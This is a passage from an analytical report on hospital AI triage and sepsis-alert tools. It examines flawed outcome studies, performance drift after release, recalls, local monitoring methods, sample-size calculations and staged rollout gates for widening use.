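The most dramatic claim for AI triage comes from a state hospital in Istanbul. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) divided 18,000 adults into three groups of 6,000. Nurses triaged one group with Infermedica's software, one with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) and one with the Manchester Triage System. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47), and 39% lower than with ESI. Infermedica now opens a one-page brief for hospitals with the 61% figure, labeled "Independent study". Boğa reports no ties to any of the three systems' makers.

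The randomisation is doubtful. The paper describes the patients as randomised but the study as observational. The study excluded people who visited more than once during it or were later transferred elsewhere, which nobody could know when a patient arrived. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient, and waived consent because the study used routine data without interventions beyond standard care. Yet the nurses had 24 hours of training in three triage systems, none of which was the hospital's standard red, yellow and green scale, so the study also has no comparison with usual care.

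The published figures raise further problems.

| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 14.95 min | 25.06 min | 34.94 min |
| Patients at "poor" risk | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Average satisfaction (out of 10) | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Lowest and highest satisfaction | 8 and 10 | 7 and 9 | 6 and 8 |

Boğa rated every patient's risk by the same definitions, based on vital signs and symptoms, so random groups of 6,000 should have had almost equal shares at "poor" risk. The Manchester group's share was twice as high. Either its patients were much sicker from the start or the triage system influenced the rating, and both explanations would undermine the comparison of deaths. The study also rated 2,404 patients at "poor" risk, even though it excluded patients with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for life-saving treatment,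 which is close to the definition of that rating.

The number of deaths is implausible too. The width of the confidence interval implies roughly 380 deaths in the Manchester group (6%) and 150 in the Infermedica group (2.5%). *Physicians' Disease Severity Ratings are Non-Inferior to the Emergency Severity Index* (Bingisser, Baerlocher and colleagues, 2020) reports that 2.4% of 6,859 Swiss emergency patients died within 30 days, including deaths after patients had left the department. The Istanbul hospital receives more than a million emergency visits a year, so even the lower rate would mean about 25,000 deaths a year in one department. The sample had almost equal numbers in every ten-year age band from 26 to 85, so it was older than a typical emergency population. That would raise the death rate somewhat, but hardly enough to explain these figures.

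Other figures do not fit the methods. Reviewers looked for triage errors in 300 charts from each group, but the results table lists 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000. The satisfaction table covers all 18,000 patients, although only 12,800 answered the survey. In each group, the scores span three whole numbers with a standard deviation of about 0.82, as they would if a third of patients had chosen each number. Real survey scores are rarely spread so evenly, and it is odd that none of 6,000 people in a crowded emergency department scored their visit below 8.

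An earlier study from the same department makes the numbers even harder to trust. *The effects of patient triage management strategies on clinical outcomes* (Boğa, 2025) compared ESI with Manchester in 12,000 patients during September and the first half of October 2024, overlapping with the later study. One table lists 59 deaths with ESI and 170 with Manchester, while another lists 122 and 328. The paper also reported that 1.5% of ESI patients needed a high level of resources, compared with 41.4% in the later study a few weeks afterward.

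Boğa cautions that the design cannot establish cause and effect, a caveat that Infermedica's headline omits. The figures are also inconsistent with one another, so they are unreliable even as a description of what happened. Without the patient-level data, a hospital should give the result no weight. By comparison, the TREWS and COMPOSER studies found relative reductions in deaths of 17% to 19% among patients with sepsis, for whom early treatment is known to matter, and the SCREEN trial found a relative reduction of 15% among all patients on its wards.

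### When earlier information changes care

Scan triage can save time only if scans are waiting. Thompson and colleagues found that in Chicago, the average time to a report on scans showing lung clots fell by about 22 minutes during working hours, when the queue was long, but hardly changed at other times. The largest saving that *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites is for brain bleeds, where the median time to detection fell from 512 to 19 minutes. Doctors had ordered those scans as routine, so radiologists would otherwise have left them for hours.

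Patients who need urgent care rarely wait long for a scan to be read, though, because doctors send the sickest to the front of the queue. In Uppsala, acute scans waited half an hour and routine ones up to a day, but the routine scans mostly showed nothing that needed quick action. Scan triage therefore mainly helps patients whose referring doctor underestimated the danger, such as an outpatient with a headache and an unsuspected bleed. These patients may benefit a great deal, but a hospital may have few of them, and an average over all flagged scans will hide their benefit.

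Studies that measure time inside a reading session can make the gain look much larger. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, and again at least four weeks later in an order set by AI. The average turnaround time fell from 876 to 82 minutes. The clock started when the radiologist began the session, not when the patient had the X-ray, and by the second session the patients already had their reports.

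Reordering also cannot explain most of the fall. Moving one X-ray forward moves others back, but the time for normal X-rays fell by 89%, almost as much as the 94% for critical ones. The likely cause is a second tool that drafted the reports and cut the median time to write one from two minutes to 32 seconds. The study provides fairly good evidence for the drafting tool but little about triage.

The time radiologists spend checking alerts can cancel the time the alerts save. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of RSNA, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that triage algorithms "can slow radiology down" because radiologists have to work out which detections are false. The Veterans Affairs figures on false flags support this.

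An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it, as it did with the successful tools. COMPOSER's alerts went to a nurse who could call the physician, TREWS asked a clinician to confirm or reject the diagnosis, and the Houston software alerted the whole thrombectomy team at once. In Uppsala, a flag appeared in a list that a radiologist was already working through. But a named recipient is not enough. The Catalan neurologists received the results directly and were responsible for the decision, but they already had the images on their phones and a direct line to the local hospital, so the software added only its ratings. They could check its rating of an angiogram against the images, but not its rating of a plain scan, which was the one meant to speed up transfers.

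The contrast with Houston suggests that part of the benefit in stroke care comes from the messaging system that vendors sell with the algorithm. Olive-Gadea and colleagues raise this possibility for earlier studies. A hospital with poor communication between its emergency department and its stroke team might get much of the gain by sending a group message after every scan for suspected stroke, though this would interrupt staff more often. No study here tested the messaging without the algorithm.

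Sepsis alerts on a ward can save more time than scan triage if they arrive before clinicians suspect the infection themselves. A radiologist will eventually read an unflagged scan, but a ward patient with early sepsis may not be due to see a doctor for hours.

Before buying triage software, a hospital can use its own timestamps to estimate the most time the software could save. If acute head scans already have a report after 28 minutes, perfect software that put every bleed at the front of the queue would save at most 28 minutes, and less if the neurosurgeon usually looks at the scan before the report is ready. If the longest delay is the wait for an ambulance or an operating theatre, faster reading will mostly lengthen that wait.

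## How performance changes after release and what monitoring can detect

Premise 6 is that a tool keeps working as well as it did when the hospital first checked it. Drift is a change in a tool's performance after release, and it can happen even if nobody changes the software. A model learns from old records which patterns go with which outcomes, so it may do worse once the data change. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* lists new clinical protocols, seasons, social behaviour and recording errors among the causes. In late 2025, the FDA asked the public how to detect drift. In its request, quoted in HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today*, the agency wrote that tests on stored data are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

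### Where drift comes from

A hospital's patient mix can change within weeks, as it did in spring 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model before and after each hospital's first case of COVID-19.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
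| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. If everyone who stayed away had been a patient without an alert, the share would have reached only 14% by the third week and the number of alerts would not have risen, but it rose by 43%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

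The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care. But even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

Equipment and data feeds change too. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) altered 21 chest CT scans to imitate different scanner settings and ran an openly available lung nodule detection model on them. The model found 57 of 126 nodules on the original scans (45%) but only 33 (26%) when the slices were 5 mm thick. Simulating lower radiation doses made little difference. The sample is tiny and the model performed poorly even on the original scans, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate how much commercial products would be affected. Still, a radiology department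 could change its slice thickness without telling the people who maintain the software.

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in the UK and found that image-processing versions and settings differed between machines and over time, though it did not test the effect on AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software ran at 12 British sites without affecting care, and that its threshold had to be reset because the data differed from those in the earlier tests.

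A feed can also fail outright. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92 of 607 analyses at the Montreal Heart Institute failed because the files contained no images of the right type. The system records each failure and its reason. Without such records, staff could not tell a scan that a triage tool had failed to analyse from one it had found normal.

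Changes in clinical practice are harder to notice. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, doctors began ordering fewer BNP and D-dimer blood tests, which help detect heart failure and clots respectively. After these changes, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After the BNP change, it fell by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. The researchers detected no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test with a more sensitive one. Gradual changes in what doctors order are not announced, as a new laboratory test normally would be. The subgroup figures are less certain than their margins of error suggest, because those margins come from repeated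 training runs and do not reflect the number of patients.

Staff may also start to use a tool for a new purpose. In its letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA warned that clinicians may not know that stroke triage software is only for prioritizing cases. If a stroke team begins to treat the absence of an alert as proof of an open artery, each missed blockage becomes more dangerous, even if the software misses no more of them than before.

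Finally, the software itself changes. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version performed better on average, with an AUROC of 0.928 compared with 0.908.

| Examinations with the top score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
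|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 |
| Cancers found between screenings (200) | 90 | 89 |
| Recalls that turned out not to be cancer (3,071) | 774 | 963 |
| All examinations (117,709) | 11,963 | 12,605 |

The totals don't show that 81 cancers gained the top score and 35 lost it. Both radiologists had rated three of those 35 at least moderately suspicious. A screening programme that gave extra attention to top scores would have found more cancers after the update, but it would also have had 5% more examinations to look at, and some cancers flagged by the old version would no longer have received that attention. A hospital can check for such changes before it switches by running both versions on its own stored scans with known outcomes.

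### What recalls and incident reports reveal

Recalls are the most visible sign that something went wrong after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events. Of these events, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's authorisation, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Makers attributed 109 events to diagnostic or measurement errors.

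The 43% figure is probably too high, because many of the devices had not been on sale long enough for a late recall. Estimates that allow for this still show the risk falling with time. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, and another 3.1% had their first recall during the next two years combined. Early recalls are more likely to reflect faults present from the start than drift, so they count against premise 1 at least as much as premise 6. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

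Triage software is unusual among devices because it has no hardware. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that makers had recalled 2.1% of stand-alone software products but 12.1% of products that combine software with equipment. Stand-alone software may be safer, or makers may correct it through ordinary updates, which Lee and colleagues left out unless makers had labelled them as recalls.

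Adverse-event reports are an even weaker signal. Manufacturers must submit them, but clinicians report voluntarily, and only if they notice a problem and connect it to the software. Ren and colleagues found no report in the FDA's adverse-event database for 29 of the 43 recalled devices. For 22 of those, they also found no safety notice in any of 18 European countries. They searched by maker and device name, so they may have missed some reports. Even so, anyone relying on the database would probably have had no warning about most of the devices later recalled. A low number of reports is therefore poor evidence that a product is working, especially as the FDA itself doubts that users readily notice errors in imaging software.

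### Checking scan triage against radiologists' reports

A hospital can monitor performance much better with its own data. This is easiest for scan triage, because a radiologist eventually reports on every scan, but comparing thousands of reports with thousands of flags is laborious.

In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) used nine language models to read the conclusion of each radiologist's report and record whether it described a brain bleed. Viz.ai's software for detecting brain bleeds had analysed 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals and flagged 1,469 of them.

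The software's score depended on which model read the reports. The score measures how well the software's flags matched the reports, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance. It was 0.52 when OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the reports and 0.57 when all nine models voted, though the scans and flags were the same. The smallest model did no better than guessing. Several models counted scalp bruises as bleeding inside the skull because the instructions did not rule them out.

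When two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports by hand, 14% were too vague or incomplete to show whether there was a bleed. "No change", for instance, can't be interpreted without the previous report. Most of the checked reports were ones on which the software and the language models disagreed, so the share of unclear reports overall is probably lower. For the same reason, the check was unlikely to find errors that the software and the language models shared.

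The radiologists could also see the software's result while they dictated. If that result led a radiologist to overlook a faint bleed, the radiologist would report no bleed and the software's result would count as a correct negative. A bleed that everyone missed would be discovered only if the patient returned. Because the reports reveal only the errors that radiologists catch, they probably make the software look somewhat better than it is.

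Clinicians' ratings of the output are a poor substitute for measuring its accuracy. In Montreal, 78% of 638 ratings were positive, but the ratings covered only 15% of the reports. Kadoury and colleagues caution that clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than routine ones, so the approval rate is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

### When a working alert looks worse

Sepsis alerts are much harder to check, because an alert can change the outcome it predicts. If a nurse responds early and the patient gets antibiotics, the patient may never develop organ dysfunction, and the records will show a false alert. An alert can also appear correct because it prompted a doctor to order the blood culture or antibiotics that most definitions of sepsis require.

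Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis if nobody saw the alerts, and the tool flags 24 of them and 97 others. Each row below describes the same software and patients.

| Effect of the alerts | Recorded sepsis cases | Measured sensitivity | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because staff do not see them | 30 | 80% | 20% |
| Early treatment prevents 8 cases | 22 | 73% | 13% |
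| Early treatment prevents 16 cases | 14 | 57% | 7% |
| Extra tests and antibiotics turn 10 false alerts into recorded sepsis | 40 | 85% | 28% |
| Treatment prevents 8 cases, and extra orders add 10 | 32 | 81% | 21% |

The tool does the most good in the third row, where it appears to be failing. A hospital might conclude that the model had drifted and retrain it on the new records. Those records would make the 16 patients whom the alerts protected look as if they had never been at risk, so the retrained model would give similar patients lower scores.

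As the final row shows, the steady sepsis rate in the four-system study of the Epic model's second version is inconclusive, because prevented and added cases could have roughly offset each other.

A hospital can keep staff responses to alerts from distorting its accuracy measurements by testing the software on patients whose alerts staff cannot see. Before launch, it can run the software in silent mode, which Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, call a bridge from development to clinical use. That run cannot detect drift that starts after launch, so the hospital has to keep some alerts hidden once the software is in use. For example, the software could score every patient but suppress the alert for a random 10%. If accuracy among these patients has fallen since the silent run, the model has drifted. If these patients fare no worse than the other 90%, the alerts may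 no longer be helping.

The objection to hiding alerts is that more patients may die. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies in which about 14% of patients died, and the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. If the alerts caused all of that difference, and 14% of patients would die without them, hiding the alerts would cause between two and three more deaths per 100 patients with sepsis.

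That estimate is uncertain because most studies of sepsis alerts are not randomised. Only 6 of the 36 studies in another review, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, were randomised. Patients whose alerts are hidden also still get usual care. Withholding alerts is therefore easiest to defend for a new model that has not been tested in a trial, and hard to defend for an alert like the one that lowered deaths in the SCREEN trial. A hospital could reduce the harm from withholding by hiding only alerts just above the threshold, where most are false, and always showing the highest scores. It would then learn less about how the tool performs for the sickest patients.

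### How many cases a hospital needs

Even with perfect labels, a hospital needs enough cases to tell drift from chance. The number needed to estimate sensitivity is

cases = 1.96² × s(1 − s) ÷ d²

where s is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 60% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.0025, or about 369 sepsis cases. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the study at Tufts, 3.3% of encounters involved sepsis, so a hospital with that rate would need about 11,200 encounters.

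The same formula works for positive predictive value (PPV), with the number of flagged patients in place of the number of cases. The table uses the Tufts figures of a 14.5% PPV and alerts for about 14% of patients.

| | Sensitivity within 5 points | Sensitivity within 10 points | PPV within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients needed | 369 with sepsis | 93 with sepsis | 529 flagged |
| Encounters needed | 11,200 | 2,800 | 3,800 |
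| Time at 415 encounters a day (Tufts) | 1 month | 1 week | 9 days |
| Time at 20 encounters a day | 18 months | 5 months | 6 months |

A small hospital can find out within months if most of its sepsis alerts are false, but it needs well over a year to learn precisely how many cases the tool misses. Measuring sensitivity also takes more work than measuring positive predictive value, because staff have to look for sepsis among unflagged patients as well as review the flagged ones.

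Detecting a change between two periods takes more cases than measuring performance in one. If a hospital collected 369 cases in each of two years and true sensitivity fell from 60% to 50%, the difference would be statistically significant only about four times in five. The UC San Diego team, which rechecks its sepsis tool every two weeks, probably has about 100 sepsis cases each time, judging by the number in its published study. At a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. A check of that size could reveal a broken data feed but not a slow decline.

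Hiding alerts adds to the wait. If Tufts hid 10% of its alerts and analysed only the patients affected, it would need nine months to reach 369 cases. Based on the pooled estimate above, that group would also include about ten deaths that alerts might have prevented. The hospital can shorten the wait by also counting all the patients the tool did not flag, since they get no alert in either group.

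A running total makes better use of the same cases than separate checks. Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts, which surgeons use to track death rates after operations, add up small departures from the expected result. For a tool that should catch 60% of cases, each missed case could add 0.6 to the total and each caught case subtract 0.4, and the total never goes below zero. While sensitivity stays at 60%, the additions and subtractions balance on average. If sensitivity falls to 50%, the total climbs by about 0.1 per case, and the hospital investigates once the total passes a preset limit. A lower limit catches drift sooner but causes more false alarms.

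### Signals that do not need a diagnosis

Some warning signs appear long before anyone knows which patients had sepsis. The simplest is the number of alerts. In the COVID-19 study, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 15% within two weeks of the first case. A daily count would have shown this increase, but not whether the additional alerts were correct.

Subasri and colleagues automated a broader version of this check. Their system compares the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones, using a 14-day window that moves forward each day, and raises a warning when the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. They found no overall shift when they treated the pandemic as one long period, but the moving window picked up a change in April 2020, during the first wave. Retraining the model after such warnings improved its performance during the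 pandemic. Because the method detects change rather than harm, it could raise a warning over a harmless change in the patients or miss a case where the same outputs have come to mean something different.

Researchers at Stanford have developed a way to check commercial software's results on individual scans. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The researchers trained five models of different designs to find brain bleeds. Each analyses the same scan as the commercial software, and the share that agree with its result becomes a confidence score. If only one agrees, the radiologist knows to look again. The method doesn't require access to the commercial product's internal workings,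 which vendors rarely allow.

In tests on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings about doubtful positive results were worthwhile at every rate of bleeding, but warnings about doubtful negatives often did more harm than good when bleeds were rare. Results from the Veterans Affairs software show why. It flagged 4,464 scans wrongly and 1,192 correctly, and it missed 384 bleeds among about 56,000 negative results. If the five models cast doubt on half of the wrong results and 5% of the right ones, about 2,230 warnings on flagged scans would be justified and 60 would not. On unflagged scans, 192 warnings would be justified and about 2,780 would not, or about 14 false warnings for each missed bleed detected.

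The five models tend to fail on scans that radiologists also find difficult, such as those with very faint bleeds. They performed better for some age, sex and racial groups than for others. Applying the method to another disease would require a new set of labelled scans. The five models and the commercial software were all trained on older scans, so a new scanner could cause them to make the same errors, and agreement between them would then stay high while accuracy fell.

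### When the AI judge changes

Language models that judge another system's work, as in the brain-bleed study, can also drift. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, point out that a vendor's update to the underlying model creates a new judge even if the product keeps its name. In one audit of software that writes clinical notes, just rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

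If a triage tool's measured sensitivity falls from 85% to 78%, the cause may be a change in the tool, the patients or the judge. The paper recommends two checks. The hospital should regularly have the judge grade a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If its answers change, the judge has changed. Clinicians should also review a random sample of new cases, because a judge that is stable on old reports may still misread a new reporting style. The sample should include cases on which the judge and the tool agree, since both may have made the same mistake. A hospital can also avoid surprise updates by running an openly available model on its own computers, as Flanders and colleagues did with eight of their nine models.

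Health chatbots depend on AI judges more than any other triage tool does, because no radiologist reads every answer and the company rarely learns what happened to the user. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, write in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that complaints and serious incident reports are unlikely to be enough on their own. They also describe drift caused by users changing how they phrase questions as they get used to a product.

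Automated judges are poor at catching the errors that matter most in triage. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of a support system for pediatricians in which judges passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another test, judges could barely tell a complete clinical note from one with a fact removed. A chatbot makes the same kind of error when it fails to tell a patient to call an ambulance. Until judges can catch such omissions, a company will need clinicians to read a random sample of its chatbot's conversations to measure how often it undertriages.

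## What evidence should be required before use is widened

A rollout gate is a result, set in advance, that a tool must reach before a hospital or regulator widens its use. The gates are ordered because the six premises need different tests. A hospital can check a tool's accuracy on stored records without affecting patients. To learn how nurses respond, it has to show them the alerts, and to learn whether the alerts help, it has to compare similar patients treated with and without them.

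### How many cleared devices have trial evidence

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, using the FDA's list and the American College of Radiology's catalogue. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries and searched PubMed, a database of medical papers.

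| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial with a patient outcome as its main result | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient outcomes included death, major illness, hospital readmission and the ability to manage daily life. Radiology had by far the most devices but only 3 trials for 1,059 of them, compared with 12 trials for 126 cardiovascular devices. Of the 34 trials, 28 used accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit as their main result, and device makers sponsored 32. Nine reported results for at least one subgroup of patients.

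The count is probably too low. The trial numbers came from FDA summaries, which manufacturers write at the time of clearance, so trials that started later would not appear in them. Hospitals ran the Houston stroke trial on software they were already using, and the search could easily miss a trial like that. The researchers also did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and they had no comparison group of devices without AI. But even if they missed nine in ten outcome trials, the true figure would be 30 devices, or about 2%.

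One of the paper's main examples of harm, the Epic Sepsis Model, was not a cleared device.

### Testing the proposed ladder

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a ladder with three phases, modelled on drug development:

- **Phase 0**, before clearance: makers test the device on stored data from varied patients and report their demographics.
- **Phase 1**, around clearance: a study follows at least 500 patients in ordinary clinical work, with measures of safety and usability chosen in advance.
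- **Phase 2**, after clearance: a trial at several centres follows at least 2,000 patients, measures patient outcomes and analyses subgroups chosen in advance.

They defend the figure of 500 by pointing out that 73.5% of the trials they found were smaller. That shows the standard is stricter than current practice, but not that it is strict enough. How much a trial of 500 patients can show depends on how many of them have the condition.

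| | 500 patients | 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases, at the Tufts rate of 3.3% | 17 | 66 |
| Margin of error on a sensitivity of 60% | ±24 points | ±12 points |
| Scans with a lung clot, at the Chicago rate of 15% | 75 | 300 |
| Margin of error on a sensitivity of 90% | ±7 points | ±3 points |

A study of 500 patients gives a useful estimate of the share of lung clots a tool catches, but for sepsis the result would be compatible with a tool that catches anywhere from 36% to 84% of cases. The study can still show that staff find a tool unusable. If the tool flags 14% of patients, as at Tufts, staff will see 70 flagged patients, which is enough to measure their response rate to within about 12 percentage points. But only about ten of the 70 will have sepsis, so the study will show little about how staff treat correct alerts.

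A trial of 2,000 patients is also too small to study deaths from sepsis. If 3.3% had sepsis, that would be 66 patients, of whom about nine would die. If alerts cut the risk of death among patients with sepsis from 14% to 11.3%, the difference in the pooled studies, a trial would need about 4,900 patients with sepsis, or roughly 150,000 hospital encounters, for an 80% chance of detecting it. It would need more if it randomised whole wards. Even a trial of 2,000 patients who all had sepsis would detect the difference less than half the time.

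Other outcomes need far fewer patients. The Houston trial detected an 11-minute reduction in treatment time with 243 patients, because every patient had the condition and contributed a measurement. A rule about evidence should therefore set a number of urgent cases and a margin of error rather than a total number of patients, since the total needed depends on how common the condition is.

### Six gates

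The sequence below starts with the tests that are cheapest and safest for patients.

| Gate | Failure it exposes | Main measure | Basis for the threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | The maker never tested the tool on such patients or equipment | Match between the test patients and local ones | The vendor or a planned local test answers every gap | Purchasing committee |
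| Local past records | Accuracy does not carry over | Sensitivity before clinicians' first order | The existing score's result at the same number of alerts | Analysts and clinicians with no tie to the vendor |
| Silent mode | Data feeds fail, or alerts are late or too many | Alerts a day, PPV, lead time, missing scores | Staff time set aside for checks | The department that will receive the alerts |
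| Limited live use | Staff ignore or misuse alerts | Share of true and false alerts followed up | The response that the expected benefit depends on | Clinical lead of the unit |
| Staged release with a comparison group | Responses do not improve care | Time to treatment, deaths, delays for unflagged patients | The smallest benefit worth the staff time | A committee with no stake in the purchase |
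| Continued use with stop rules | Performance drifts or an update changes it | Alerts a day, running count of missed cases | Results at the earlier gates | A named person can suspend; a group approves the restart |

Much of this sequence comes from published work, but it has not been tested as a whole. Kadoury and colleagues describe an audit of each model's files, a silent-mode test, monitored display to clinicians and a return to the earlier state if a problem persists. Some of their models have gone through the whole process. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* proposes staged roll-out and stopping rules set in advance for AI software that reaches patients early. Testing on stored data and then in live use follows the steps described by Abulibdeh and colleagues, although they make the first step the maker's responsibility. This report combines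 these proposals with the hospital studies to arrive at the comparison group during staged release, most of the threshold rules and the division of decisions.

For example, a hospital might have 100 encounters a day, a sepsis rate of 3.3%, and a sepsis tool that performs as the second version of Epic's tool did at Tufts.

The document check takes days. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Cajas Ordóñez suggests that buyers ask for the trial's registration number and main result, and ask whether the test patients resemble their own and whom the trial excluded. The check should also cover the software files. The Montreal team's audit found that one model's fact sheet named the wrong type of scan and that several models lacked files they needed to run, though none of those models has reached clinicians.

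Local past records can supply precise figures without a wait. Estimating sensitivity to within five points takes about 369 sepsis cases, which this hospital already has in its last four months of records. A small hospital would have to go back further, but it probably has enough records. The analysts should count only the scores produced before clinicians' first order. They should also choose the alert threshold at this stage, because a threshold that suits one hospital can fail at another. The tool should also outperform a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, like the one in the SCREEN trial. If the rule finds as many patients with the same number of alerts, the hospital has little reason to buy a model.

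A tool can look more accurate on stored records than it would be in live use, because staff may have corrected entries or added late results that a live system would not have had. Running the tool in silent mode, on live data but without showing staff its results, tests for this. In a month, the example hospital would see about 99 sepsis cases and 420 flagged patients, enough to measure sensitivity to within ten percentage points and PPV to within about three. If sensitivity was 60% on past records and is 40% in the silent run, the likely cause is the live data feed.

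The silent run also shows whether staff have time to check the tool's alerts. The tool would flag about 14 patients a day, two of them with sepsis. At five minutes a check, that is 70 minutes of nursing time a day, or 35 minutes for each true case. The tool passes if the department can spare 90 minutes a day, but if it can spare only 45, the hospital must either raise the threshold and accept more missed cases, or stop. The department should agree its limit before the run starts, because it is tempting to overstate the time available once the contract is signed.

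During limited live use, when one or two units see the alerts, the hospital should measure whether staff follow up true alerts more often than false ones. The override rate does not measure this. With TREWS, a lower death rate was associated with a clinician confirming the alert within three hours. A hospital that expects a similar benefit should therefore require that staff assess most true alerts in that time.

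The reasons staff give for disagreeing are also useful. In Montreal, clinicians rated 140 results negatively. They cited a missed finding in 41 cases, the wrong images or the wrong side of the body in 19, and a slow result in 14. A hospital can often fix the last two kinds of fault in the set-up without changing the model.

**Staged release** means extending the tool to more wards or hospitals in random order, as the SCREEN and Houston trials did. Those still waiting serve as the comparison group. This delays the benefit very little, because a hospital rarely has enough trainers to start every ward in the same week. A before-and-after comparison is easier, but it can lead evaluators to attribute to the software gains that came from something else, as in the Catalan stroke study.

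A single hospital will usually have to judge this gate by time to treatment. The example hospital would need about four years to collect 4,900 patients with sepsis, while ten such hospitals together would need five months. For scan triage, the committee should also check how long unflagged urgent scans wait, since moving one scan up the queue pushes another down.

The last stage, monitoring, continues for as long as the tool is in use. The hospital compares the daily alert count and the running total of missed cases with the results from silent mode, and it decides beforehand how large a change will trigger action. At the Montreal Heart Institute, a model that breaches the limits on fairness and performance goes back to silent mode for a new test, and the hospital returns to the earlier state if the problem remains. After a vendor updates a tool, the hospital should also retest it on past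 records and in a short silent run.

Stop rules need someone with the authority to apply them. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, urges hospitals to settle who has that authority before they introduce a tool. The article distinguishes between overriding a single result, suspending the tool across a unit and deciding that it is safe to bring back. The nurse in charge of a night shift could reasonably do the first two, while the decision to bring the tool back can wait for people who have seen the data.

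Suspending a sepsis model can also harm patients if its alerts were saving lives. The hospital could use a simple vital-signs alert in its place.

### Who should have to produce the evidence

People who agree that clearance is not enough still disagree about who should do the rest of the testing, and when.

In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman and Pencina (2025) argue that devices should be cleared first and that selected ones should then be monitored voluntarily. Coleman is a fellow at the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, and Pencina is chief data scientist at Duke Health. They would monitor only devices that have unpredictable output and a real prospect of causing harm. For devices that keep adapting after release, makers would rerun their original tests at increasingly long intervals. For devices that are unpredictable by design, hospitals would collect errors and safety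 events from health records and share the totals.

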